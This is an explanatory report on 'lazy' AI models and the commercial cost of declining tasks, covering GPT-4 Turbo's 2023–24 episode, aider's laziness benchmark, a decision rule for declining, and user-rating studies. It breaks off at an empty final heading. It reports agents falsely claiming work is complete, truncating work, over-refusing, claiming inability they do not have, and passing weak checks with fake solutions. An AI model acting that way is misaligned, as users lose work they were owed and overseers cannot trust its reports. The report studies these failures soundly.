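# User complaints about lazy AI models and the commercial cost of declining tasks

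## What users call laziness, and when declining a task pays

Companies sell large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, as chatbots and as agents. Chatbots answer questions, while agents use tools to carry out tasks such as opening files, running commands, querying a database or issuing a refund. Since late 2023, users of both have complained in waves that the models are lazy. The complaints concerned OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 to early 2024, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code from February to April 2026. By July 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) had applied the same word to agents that skip most of a job and report that all of it is done.

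Laziness here means that a model does less of a task than the user asked for and less than it can do. The term implies no motive. Users apply it more loosely, to at least four behaviours that have different causes and need different remedies.

### Four behaviours under one word

The most obvious kind of laziness users complain about is truncated work. A programmer pastes in a 400-line file and asks for the whole file back with one function rewritten. The model returns the function and replaces the other lines with a comment such as "rest of code here". A firmer request often gets the whole file, which shows that the model could have written it. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, produced about 326 words when asked for 1,000, and nearly three times as many when pressed for detail.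 When asked for a list of eight to ten items, it stopped at five.

In a policy refusal, the model declines a task for safety, legal or ethical reasons. Suppose the programmer asks for a script that tries thousands of passwords against a login page, and the model refuses. Most people would call the refusal right if the page belongs to someone else. But if the programmer owns the site and is testing its defences, it may be an over-refusal, meaning the model declined a request it should have carried out. To the programmer, this looks like avoiding work.

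In an inability statement, the model declines a task because it cannot do it or because nobody could. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to run the tests and fix whatever fails, but the agent has no access to a command line, so it replies that it cannot run them. In the related case of handing back, the agent returns the task, or a decision, to a person before finishing. For example, it might write the fix and then ask the programmer to run the tests, which is laziness if the agent has a command line but the only honest course if it doesn't.

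False completion is reporting that work is finished when it is not. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to re-check a task item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete, but the developer got an error when trying it because the database lacked a column the code needed. Nolan relays a cruder case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to review, received a full report on all 80, and found that the agent had opened only 11.

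These behaviours overlap. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of whether models write to a requested length, describes models that decline long assignments or deliver only an outline, citing excessive length or platform limits. It attributes these failures to something other than inherent limits, which makes them truncated work presented as inability. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) tried to sort refusals into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not, but gave up on keeping the categories exclusive. For example, a request for a gory picture sent to a text-only model belongs in both.

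### Feasible or infeasible, attempt or decline

Whether an agent is wrong to decline depends on the task. A task is infeasible if the agent cannot complete it with the tools, access and information it has. The table has four cells, one for each combination of feasibility and the agent's choice to attempt or decline. It excludes requests that the agent should decline on policy grounds.

| | The agent attempts the task | The agent declines |
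|---|---|---|
| Feasible task | The useful case, although the attempt may still fail | Laziness or over-refusal: the user goes without work that the agent could have done |
| Infeasible task | Wasted effort, possible damage, possibly a false completion | A correct decline: the user learns early that something is missing |

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) use a similar grid and give an example of the bottom row, a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. They treat feasibility as a property of the task and its surroundings, separate from skill, since an agent can rightly attempt a feasible task and still fail. In their baseline test, the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the obstacle in 84.4% of blocked tasks. It stopped properly, for the right reason and without inventing a result, in only 40.6%, so recognizing that a task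 is impossible and declining it are evidently separate abilities.

A test of declining has to include tasks the agent should carry out as well as tasks it should decline, because an agent that refuses everything gets all of the second kind right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ by a single change, which makes one task in each pair wrong to carry out. An agent scores only if it completes the right task and holds back on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. How well models held back was also largely independent of how well they solved tasks, so there is little reason to expect that stronger models will fix the problem on their own.

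Users see none of this grid. They mostly ask for things they believe are possible, but they have rarely checked. To tell a correct decline from a lazy one, they would need to know which tools the agent had and what it found in the files, or do the task by hand. A reason from the model helps only if it is true, and models don't always give one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that 23% of the refusals gave no reason; for GPT-4o the share was 92%. Refusals of ordinary coding requests may well give reasons more often. Still, a bare "I can't assist with that" is equally consistent with a policy refusal, an inability to do the task and laziness.

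Users also have more reason to suspect a decline when most requests are feasible. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 95 of every 100 requests are feasible, and that an agent wrongly declines 5% of those and rightly declines four of the other five. It then declines about nine requests, nearly five of them by mistake. A user who assumes each decline is a mistake will be right slightly more often than not, even though this agent handles both kinds of task fairly well. Users can therefore make the same complaint about a correct decline as about a lazy one, and a developer's count of complaints about declining will include both.

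### Where a developer can change the behaviour

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then adjust how it responds in a stage called post-training. Von Recum and colleagues explain that models learn to refuse during this stage, partly from example replies and partly from ratings.

In preference training, raters compare replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer typically fits a second model to their choices, then adjusts the main model toward replies that the second model scores highly. If raters, who often cannot check feasibility either, prefer a confident attempt to "I can't", declines become rarer even without a rule against them. Raters' preferences can also affect the length of replies. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that graders favoured long answers, that models learned to keep going, and that developers then pushed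 for concision to contain costs, sometimes so hard that models did less than users asked. This is one practitioner's account, and *Quantifying Laziness* offers training toward concision only as a hypothesis.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. For code, the grader is often an automatic check of whether the tests pass. If a pass scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an honest "I don't know how to do this" gets the same score as a failed attempt, while making an attempt gives the model some chance of passing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Their argument concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers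 use to compare models, and nine of the ten they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On an infeasible task, every honest reply scores 0, so a fake solution scores higher if the check is weak enough to let it pass.

Either kind of training may also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined the internal activity of openly available models and found that declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety share a common component, although the two also differ. If commercial models work the same way, training them to reduce over-refusal could also make them less likely to say honestly when they can't do something, though this is a conjecture that the study did not test.

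The remaining places to adjust this behavior don't require changing the trained model. One is the system prompt, which is text that the developer, or a company building on the model, puts ahead of the conversation, such as an instruction to finish the task before replying. Written instructions do change when a model gives up. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, with no confidence threshold in its instructions, abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%, and that it abstained more often when the instructions demanded more confidence.

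Raising a model's reasoning effort, the setting for how much it works through a problem before it acts, does not reliably improve its judgment about when to stop. The closest measurement compares reasoning switched on with reasoning switched off. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could complete, removed the tools that every successful run had used, and counted how often models carried on anyway. Rates ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for the smallest of the Qwen3.5 models, an open family from Alibaba. Reasoning cut the rate by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen models. In the largest, it raised the rate from 40.0% to 44.7%, because the model tended to suggest workarounds where the version without reasoning said that it had no suitable tool.

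Declining also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, system prompt and settings and controls when a run ends. Chen and colleagues kept the model fixed and let an automated search rewrite the harness. On the blocked command-line tasks used in the search, correct deferral rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. On retail customer-service tasks, when the search selected a harness only for declining, that harness solved just 9 of 32 new feasible tasks, down from 19, and did no better on new blocked ones. The samples are small, with one run per task, but a developer can evidently make an agent much more or much less likely to decline without retraining the model.

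### The decision rule

How often should an agent decline, from the developer's point of view? Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds and V the value of a success. Let L be the cost of a failed attempt, and D the cost of a decline. An attempt is then worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, and a decline is worth −D. Declining is better when

p < (L − D) / (V + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that V = 10 and L = 5. If declining costs 1, the threshold is 4/15, or about 0.27, and the agent should decline when its chance of success is lower than that. If complaints and lost customers raise D to 4, the threshold drops to 0.07. Once D reaches L, declining is never the better choice, even on a task the agent knows to be impossible, because when p is zero the agent is only comparing the cost of failing, L, with the cost of declining, D.

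*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces the study of such trade-offs to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, on classifiers that may reject a case instead of labelling it. In Chow's version the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct label, so the classifier should reject when its confidence is below 1 − c. The formula above gives the same threshold when V = 0, L = 1 and D = c. *READY or Not* (2026) applies this line of work to business agents that either accept their own result or escalate the case to a person. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar rule for benchmarks, in which the model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scores 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for an error. At t = 0.75 an error loses 3 points. Their scheme sets D to zero, which a commercial developer cannot do.

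L includes computing and damage. Cheng and colleagues found that runs which carried on to failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text by which developers meter and price a model's work) as runs which stopped early. Liu and colleagues saw agents cancel a traveller's flight before finding that there was no suitable replacement. The traveller bears most of that loss, and the developer shares it only through any refunds, bad ratings or cancelled subscriptions that follow.

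That requires somebody to notice the failure, and agents often don't help users do so. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, agents reported the step complete and named no shortcoming in 52% of the steps they failed. Suppose users notice only 30% of failures, and the rest cost the developer nothing. L then averages 1.5 instead of 5. With D back at 1, the threshold falls from 0.27 to 0.04, so the agent would have to be about 96% sure of failing before declining paid. If D were 1.5, declining would never pay. The incentive to decline may be weaker still, since a user who mistakes a failure for a success may pay for it as one. If each unnoticed failure earns the full 10, a failed attempt is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 on average, so the developer gains even from attempts that cannot succeed.

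No developer is known to set its training by this formula, but it is useful because it separates whether users and the market raise D from whether training changes as a result. Complaints, ratings, prices and announced fixes are public and bear directly on D. The link to training is harder to establish because, as von Recum and colleagues point out, the datasets used to teach models when to decline remain largely proprietary. Any claim that commercial pressure has trained honest declines out of models therefore rests mostly on inference from what developers publish about their methods and how their models behave afterwards.

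## GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 to early 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. It was cheaper than GPT-4 and accepted much longer inputs. Paying subscribers used it in ChatGPT, while programmers used it through the API, which let their own software send requests to the model. OpenAI billed API use by the token. Users were calling the model lazy by the end of the month.

### From the first complaints to the announced fix

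Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked GPT-4 for a list of upcoming calendar dates, and the model suggested he try a different tool. When he asked for about 50 lines of code, it gave him a few examples to use as a template for finishing the work himself. Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, reported both cases on 1 December, along with Wensing's view that GPT had become "more resistant to doing tedious work".

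Another user asked ChatGPT to fill in a CSV file with a list of products. The model replied that the full extraction "would be quite lengthy" and filled in one entry, leaving the user to add the rest, according to Jeffrey in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*. Science Times (2023) dates what seems to be the same exchange to the day after Thanksgiving. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, ran informal tests and thought the complaints might be true. He told his followers that the model still knew how to do the tasks but prompted users to do the work, CIO Dive reported.

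Some complaints about ChatGPT that winter had little to do with laziness. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) describes Reddit users who asked for a short summary and received an essay. It also describes a user who was told by ChatGPT that it couldn't browse the internet. When the user typed "yes you can", ChatGPT seemed to change its answer.

On 8 December, OpenAI acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 getting lazier in a post from ChatGPT's account on X. It wrote that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional", and said it was looking into a fix (OpenAI, 2023). The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* collects follow-up posts in which the company added that perhaps only some prompts were getting worse results, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice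 such a pattern.

One user asked under the post how a model could change its behaviour if nobody had changed the model. At least two explanations are consistent with OpenAI's statement. The version of 11 November may have been lazy from the start, and users took a couple of weeks to notice. Or something the statement did not cover may have changed, such as ChatGPT's system prompt or the software that serves the model. Matsakis reported that two OpenAI employees had already blamed a known software bug for at least some of the trouble.

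The fix came on 25 January 2024, seven weeks after the statement. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-0125-preview, that completes tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". TechRadar's *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* pointed out that this applied only to the Turbo preview, so people using GPT-3.5 or the standard GPT-4 might still see problems. On 4 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that GPT-4 had been slow to act on its New Year's resolutions and wrote that it "should now be much less lazy" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future*). He didn't say which version he meant or what had changed.

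OpenAI did not say in any of these statements what had caused the behaviour, how many requests it affected, or what the company had done in training to reduce it. It also published no measurements from before or after the fix, and did not answer requests for comment from Matsakis, CIO Dive or Nagpaul.

### Aider's laziness benchmark

Anyone checking whether the fix had worked therefore had to rely on outsiders. The most useful measurement comes from aider, a command-line tool for editing code by instructing a language model. Its developer, Paul Gauthier, already had a benchmark of 133 small Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of them, the ones with the most code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a harder test that he built in December 2023.

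He scanned nine popular open-source Python projects for long methods (functions that belong to a class) sitting inside classes at least twice their size. He kept only methods that a programmer could move out of the class without rewriting them. That gave 89 tasks. In each one, the model has to turn the method into a free-standing function with the same name and update the places that call it. This is essentially cutting and pasting a long stretch of code, which tempts a lazy model to write "include original method body" instead of the body. A program then checks that

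- the edited file is still valid Python;
- the new function exists outside the class;
- the new function contains about as much code as the old method, counted in units of the program's parsed structure, so that a placeholder comment in place of the code fails;
- the class is still there and has shrunk by about the size of the method.

Aider calls this a basic sanity check because it doesn't show that the new code works. The benchmark also tracked laziness more directly, through signs such as new comments containing an ellipsis.

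With aider's existing edit format, in which the model quotes the lines to find and then their replacements, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the 89 tasks and left lazy comments in 12. Gauthier then had it write unified diffs, the format in which version-control software displays changes, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. This change to the harness, without any retraining, raised the score to 61% and cut the number of tasks with lazy comments to four. Gauthier guesses that the model writes diffs more rigorously because programs usually read them, whereas a person can be told to fill in the gaps.

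Pleading with the model worked less well. One user replied to OpenAI's December post that telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" fixed the problem. But when Aider tested a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatized by truncated code, scores fell in both edit formats.

The headline figure of "3X less lazy" refers to the drop in tasks with lazy comments, from 12 to four. The overall score measures much more than laziness. When the model scored 20%, it failed about 71 tasks but left lazy comments in only 12. Switching to diffs gained about 36 passes, and the drop in lazy comments can explain at most eight of them. Much of the rest probably came from edits that aider could now apply correctly.

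Gauthier ran the same benchmark on the January model when it appeared. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that it scored worse than the November model with unified diffs. With the older edit format it scored better than the November model, but below what either model achieved with diffs. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with Vision in April 2024. It scored 34% on the same benchmark, and aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models "by a significant margin". On the 133 small exercises it scored 62%, only slightly behind the other GPT-4 models at 63% to 66%, so the deficit showed mainly on tasks that required writing a lot of code. Aider kept the November model as its default.

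Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, last updated in April 2025, gives figures for all three releases.

| GPT-4 Turbo release | Edit format | Tasks completed correctly | Tasks in the correct edit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Unified diff | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| January 2024 | Unified diff | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| April 2024 | Unified diff | 34.1% | 30.7% |
| April 2024 | Older format | 21.4% | 6.8% |

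These numbers support the claim that the January model did worse, but less firmly than the title of aider's report states it. The November model scored 50.6% here but 61% in December with the same edit format, and the difference is unexplained. That difference is about nine of the 89 tasks, compared with a gap of 15 between the November and January models. If the task results are independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 about one time in fifty. The April model is level with January's in these numbers, so its "significant margin" has disappeared. Aider published no count of lazy comments for the January or April model, so some of the decline may be due to ordinary coding errors.

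Aider's most direct test of laziness did not show the fix, but the improvement in the older edit format gave OpenAI's claim some basis. OpenAI had also said only that it intended to reduce laziness. Meanwhile, the April release led both the overall and coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two anonymous replies, Hi-Network reported that month.

### Cost, safety training or chance

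Many users suspected that OpenAI was making ChatGPT do less to save money. Matsakis explains why this was plausible. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated in February 2023 that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and in mid-November OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its capacity. A chatbot that does less work costs less to run and frees up machines. But Matsakis found no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and the later statements contain none.

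The motive to cut costs also fits only part of OpenAI's business. ChatGPT Plus subscribers paid a flat $20 a month, so shorter replies saved OpenAI money. API customers paid by the token, so OpenAI earned less from them when the model left code out, yet aider's benchmark showed lazy coding in the API models too. OpenAI could still have trained one model with ChatGPT's costs in mind and sold it through both ChatGPT and the API.

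A more technical version of the theory is that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo, training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one, and that some ability was lost in the process. The Decoder mentions this as a hypothesis for why Turbo solved fewer problems than GPT-4 on one coding benchmark. Distillation would explain forgotten solutions better than a refusal to copy out code the model has just read.

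Aider's results allow a rough comparison with the older model. With unified diffs, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 59% and Turbo scored 61%, although 28% of the files were too long for the older model to process. It therefore passed about 82% of the files it could process. Those files were shorter and left less code to skip, so the 82% isn't directly comparable with Turbo's 61%. Turbo may well have been lazier than its predecessor, but this benchmark can't show by how much.

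Safety training is another possible cause, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might become more likely to refuse other requests too. The best evidence for a link comes from two earlier models. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the June version was less willing to answer sensitive questions and worse at following instructions. This doesn't show that one change caused the other.

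Little in the complaints suggests that the model declined tasks for safety reasons. A list of calendar dates is harmless, and where the model's response included a reason, as with the CSV file, the reason was length. In a post that Jeffrey quotes, Will Depue of OpenAI admitted to problems with over-refusals and said the company was also working on "a recent laziness issue", so he evidently regarded them as different faults.

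So far as OpenAI explained the problem, it said that training is unpredictable. It called the process an "artisanal multi-person effort" and wrote that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeable differences, including in writing style and refusal behaviour, CIO Dive reported. An OpenAI developer known as Roon later said much the same about GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*. The explanation carries some weight because it comes from people who have seen the training runs. But outsiders can't check it, because OpenAI doesn't release the sibling models it could have shipped instead. It also explains only why some version might turn out lazy, not why so many did.

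Laziness wasn't confined to one release or company. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* reports that a DeepSeek model wrote 130 words on a long-form assignment and 712 when pressed for detail. By 2026, users were calling Anthropic's Claude Code lazy too. A shared cause, such as training toward brevity, would fit that pattern better than a chance problem in a single training run, although nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test that explanation on GPT-4 Turbo.

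Unpredictable training also doesn't explain why OpenAI released the model. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that it tests new models offline and in live trials with users, then decides from the data whether they are improvements. If GPT-4 Turbo went through this process, either the tests didn't detect the laziness or OpenAI decided that other gains outweighed it.

### The winter-break hypothesis

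The best-known theory, which began half as a joke, was that the model might have learned to do less work in December. ChatGPT's instructions include the current date, and its training text comes from people, who tend to slow down that month and put off big projects until the new year. One user suggested "seasonal depression" in the thread under OpenAI's post, and others soon called the idea the winter-break hypothesis.

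On 11 December, Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, used the API to test whether the date in the system prompt affected the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies. He used one coding prompt, which asked for a machine-learning task without the usual software libraries, and two system prompts, one dated May and the other December. He collected 477 replies to each. Willison (2023) reproduces his figures, an average of 4,298 characters per reply with the May date and 4,086 with the December date. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave a probability below 2.28 in ten million of a gap this large if the date made no difference.

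Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, tried to reproduce the result and couldn't. In a 12 December post quoted by Science Times, he still found no effect with a sample size of 240. He added that reply lengths were not normally distributed, so a t-test was the wrong test. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he found no significant difference with a test suited to such data. CIO Dive mentions other users who had trouble reproducing the result. Jeffrey writes that somebody did reproduce it independently but doesn't say who, so the claim carries little weight.

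Arawjo's statistical objection is weaker than it sounds, because a t-test compares averages, and with hundreds of replies in each group the averages are almost normally distributed even if the individual lengths aren't. His failure to reproduce the gap matters more. Lynch's figures imply that reply lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters. With that spread, a repeat with 240 replies per date should detect a gap of 212 characters more than nine times in ten, or about three times in four if 240 was the total for both dates. One failed repeat is therefore good evidence against a stable effect, though it doesn't rule one out.

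Research from 2026 suggests that Lynch may have measured the model's sensitivity to prompt wording rather than a seasonal effect. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models through standard tests with every date of 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt. On a set of coding problems, the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 4.8 percentage points and reached 7.3. But no season was better than another on the multiple-choice tests, where the paper looked for a trend over the year. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. In the one model checked, rewording the system prompt in other ways moved accuracy about as much as changing the date did.

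In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) swapped one ordinary date for another in six openly available models and found that the length of an answer also changed, by 5% to 27% on average depending on the model. These figures measure the typical change in a single answer, so they aren't directly comparable to Lynch's 5% gap between two averages. They do show that a date can affect a reply even when no holiday is involved.

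Lynch compared only two dates, using one prompt. To show that December was special, he would have needed to compare May with June and October too, and to try several prompts. Neither of the 2026 studies tested GPT-4 Turbo, so a small December effect in that model remains possible, but it would hardly explain the complaints. A reply that is 5% shorter still contains nearly all of the code, whereas Wensing got a few examples instead of 50 lines.

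### What the laziness cost, and which tasks it affected

The cost of a declined task to an AI developer depends on what users do next, and there is little public evidence of what GPT-4 Turbo's users did. In a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, titled *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, a user wrote that he had dropped a plan to buy Cursor for his whole team because it would have forced them onto the Turbo models. He thought it would be easier to get an OpenAI API key and use the older GPT-4. Cursor would therefore have lost the sale, but OpenAI would have kept the customer. Aider's decision to stay with the November model likewise moved its users from one OpenAI product to another.

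The Stanford researcher James Zou told CIO Dive that if a company builds a model into its software and the model "suddenly gets lazy", everything that depends on its output could break. Yet customers weren't visibly leaving. When OpenAI announced the fix, over 70% of requests from its GPT-4 API customers were already going to GPT-4 Turbo. Judging by the public record, complaints and bad press were enough to make OpenAI acknowledge the problem within about two weeks and release a new model seven weeks after that, though it may also have had private figures on cancellations.

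Almost all the complaints were about work the model could have done. Matsakis noted that ChatGPT clearly still had the ability, and that rephrasing the request was sometimes enough. The tasks in aider's benchmark were also feasible, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 completed 92.1% of them on the same leaderboard. Training a model to do more of this work doesn't teach it to be dishonest, and neither the complaints nor the benchmark included a case where the right answer was to stop. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether commercial pressure discourages honest declines.

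The nearest thing to such evidence is the case of the user who was falsely told that ChatGPT couldn't browse. AI Snake Oil, writing about earlier changes in GPT-4, observed that it is little comfort to users to hear that an ability still exists if they can no longer access it in the usual way. Someone who has typed "yes you can" and been proved right has good reason to type it again, even when the model really can't do the task. OpenAI described the fault it was correcting as a model that "doesn't complete a task", which fits a lazy reply and an honest decline equally well. OpenAI has not said whether its training distinguished between the two.

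## How users rate being told no: votes and experiments

The GPT-4 Turbo complaints show that users dislike it when a model declines work, but not how much. They come from people annoyed enough to post, and they don't show how those people would have felt about a wrong answer. Researchers have since measured reactions more systematically by asking paid participants to rate replies, counting votes between pairs of replies, and checking whether people kept typing after a refusal. Nearly all of this research is about chatbots.

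### Refusals rate below wrong answers

The most direct comparison comes from Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In February 2026 they recruited 599 US adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant worked through 18 questions in what looked like a live chatbot and rated every reply, but the researchers had generated the replies beforehand with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions were of general interest, such as whether tap water is safe to drink and what happens if you swallow gum.

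Each reply was one of three kinds:

- a genuine answer, two short sentences long, which the researchers had checked;
- a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer, which they produced by having the model change something important in the genuine one;
- a refusal, which read "I am unable to answer that question" or nearly so.

Some participants saw a refusal that included a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. These refusals count as inability statements here because they don't mention safety, law or ethics.

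Of the five groups, one saw no refusals, two saw two refusals among the 18 replies, and two saw four. The remaining replies were half genuine and half hallucinated. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of every reply except the refusals on a similar scale.

| Group | Satisfaction: genuine | Satisfaction: hallucinated | Satisfaction: refusal | Accuracy: genuine | Accuracy: hallucinated |
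|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

In all four groups that saw refusals, participants liked them least, far less than hallucinations. Refusals without a reason scored close to the bottom of the scale. Adding a reason raised the score from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were twice as common, a reason raised the score by only 0.18, which could be due to chance. Participants in that group read each of the two reasons twice, so the reasons may have begun to look like boilerplate, though the experiment didn't test this.

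Ratings like these can fall when a model becomes more honest. Suppose a chatbot gives nine genuine answers and nine hallucinations, as in the first group, then learns to recognize two of the hallucinations and declines those questions with a reason. It now misleads people less often and answers just as many questions correctly. But if each kind of reply keeps its score from the table, average satisfaction falls from 3.38 to 3.26, or to 3.18 if the chatbot gives no reason for declining.

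Participants penalized refusals more when rating single replies than when rating the system as a whole. At the end, they rated the system on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful, and whether they intended to use it again. The group that never met a refusal rated it only 0.09 points higher on average than the other groups did (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). The difference was larger, at 0.41 points, among people with a strong need for cognitive closure, which is psychologists' term for wanting definite answers and disliking ambiguity.

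Participants also didn't rate the answers of the chatbot that sometimes admitted ignorance as any more accurate than those of the chatbot that always answered, though they might have taken such admissions as a sign that its other answers were more reliable.

### Whether participants knew the answers were wrong

Participants may have preferred an answer they knew to be false to an honest refusal, or they may have believed the false answers. Their accuracy ratings suggest something in between. On average, they rated hallucinations about 3.1 and genuine answers about 3.9, so they could partly tell them apart. But 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, where someone might put an answer they were unsure about. Participants were also probably more alert than ordinary users, because the instructions told them to judge accuracy, though not that some answers were deliberately false.

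An average of 3.1 could also come from a mixture of people who believed an answer and people who saw through it. Comparing refusals with only those hallucinations that a participant had rated as inaccurate would settle this, but Nahar and colleagues don't report that comparison. A rough substitute is to look at how closely satisfaction followed perceived accuracy. In the group with two explained refusals, perceived accuracy was 0.84 points lower for hallucinations than for genuine answers, and satisfaction was 0.78 points lower. If satisfaction kept falling at that rate, an answer that looked completely inaccurate would get a satisfaction score of about 1.1, lower than even a bare refusal. This extrapolates a long way from two averages, but it suggests that participants preferred an answer that might be right, and gives little support to the idea that they wanted answers they knew to be false.

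Participants were more favorable to refusals in general than their ratings suggest. On average, they agreed (4.12 out of 5) that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information. They were neutral (3.03) on whether they would rather get some answer than none. People can apparently approve of honest refusals in principle and still rate one lower when they want an answer.

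People also accept invented answers when no real answer exists. Nahar and colleagues cite Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), who had people ask AI-generated personas unanswerable questions. The personas made up an answer in 52% of cases, and users accepted more than half of those answers. Answering these questions is closer to an infeasible task than anything in the 2026 experiment, where every question had a known answer.

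### The reason for a refusal and its wording

Users seem to dislike policy refusals more than statements of inability. Stefan Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) analysed about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which users compare two replies. According to its main figures, as quoted by Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*, ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. The first figure is below half presumably because voters can also declare a tie. Pasch found that voters penalized technical refusals, in which the model lacks an ability or some information, less than ethical ones.

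One explanation is that an ethical refusal implies something about the user, whereas "I can't browse the internet" doesn't. But the votes alone can't establish this because, as Kireyev points out, Pasch made no causal adjustment. The two kinds of refusal answer different prompts and are probably compared with different kinds of replies. When a model refuses on ethical grounds, the other model may well have complied, and a voter who wanted the content will choose that reply. When a model says it has no live weather data, the other model often has none either. Technical refusals might therefore do better because the replies they are compared with are weaker.

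The wording of a refusal also affects how users rate it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested safety refusals on 480 Prolific participants. Each participant read a request and a benign or malicious motive to imagine. One request was for classic jokes, and the motive was either to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework the jokes to offend people. Participants then saw a reply in one of five styles, which GPT-4o had written in advance, and rated it on several seven-point scales. Each person rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings in total.

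The styles were direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Participants liked full compliance best, even when they imagined having a malicious motive. Partial compliance did best of the four styles of refusal, lowering ratings on every positive measure by less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explanation and redirection ranked between the two. Participants liked direct refusal least, and rated it particularly poorly on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again.

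In that result, partial compliance means a deliberately vague reply that sounds cooperative and never mentions refusing. Zheng and colleagues say it creates "an illusion of compliance". Such a reply may be a sensible compromise when the requested details could do harm, but the equivalent for a programmer who wants a whole file rewritten is a partly finished file that looks complete. Participants rated each reply as soon as they had read it, so they never had to rely on one and discover what was missing. A developer that used only immediate ratings to choose how its model declines would tend to favour replies that users don't recognize as declines.

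### Whether users keep talking after a refusal

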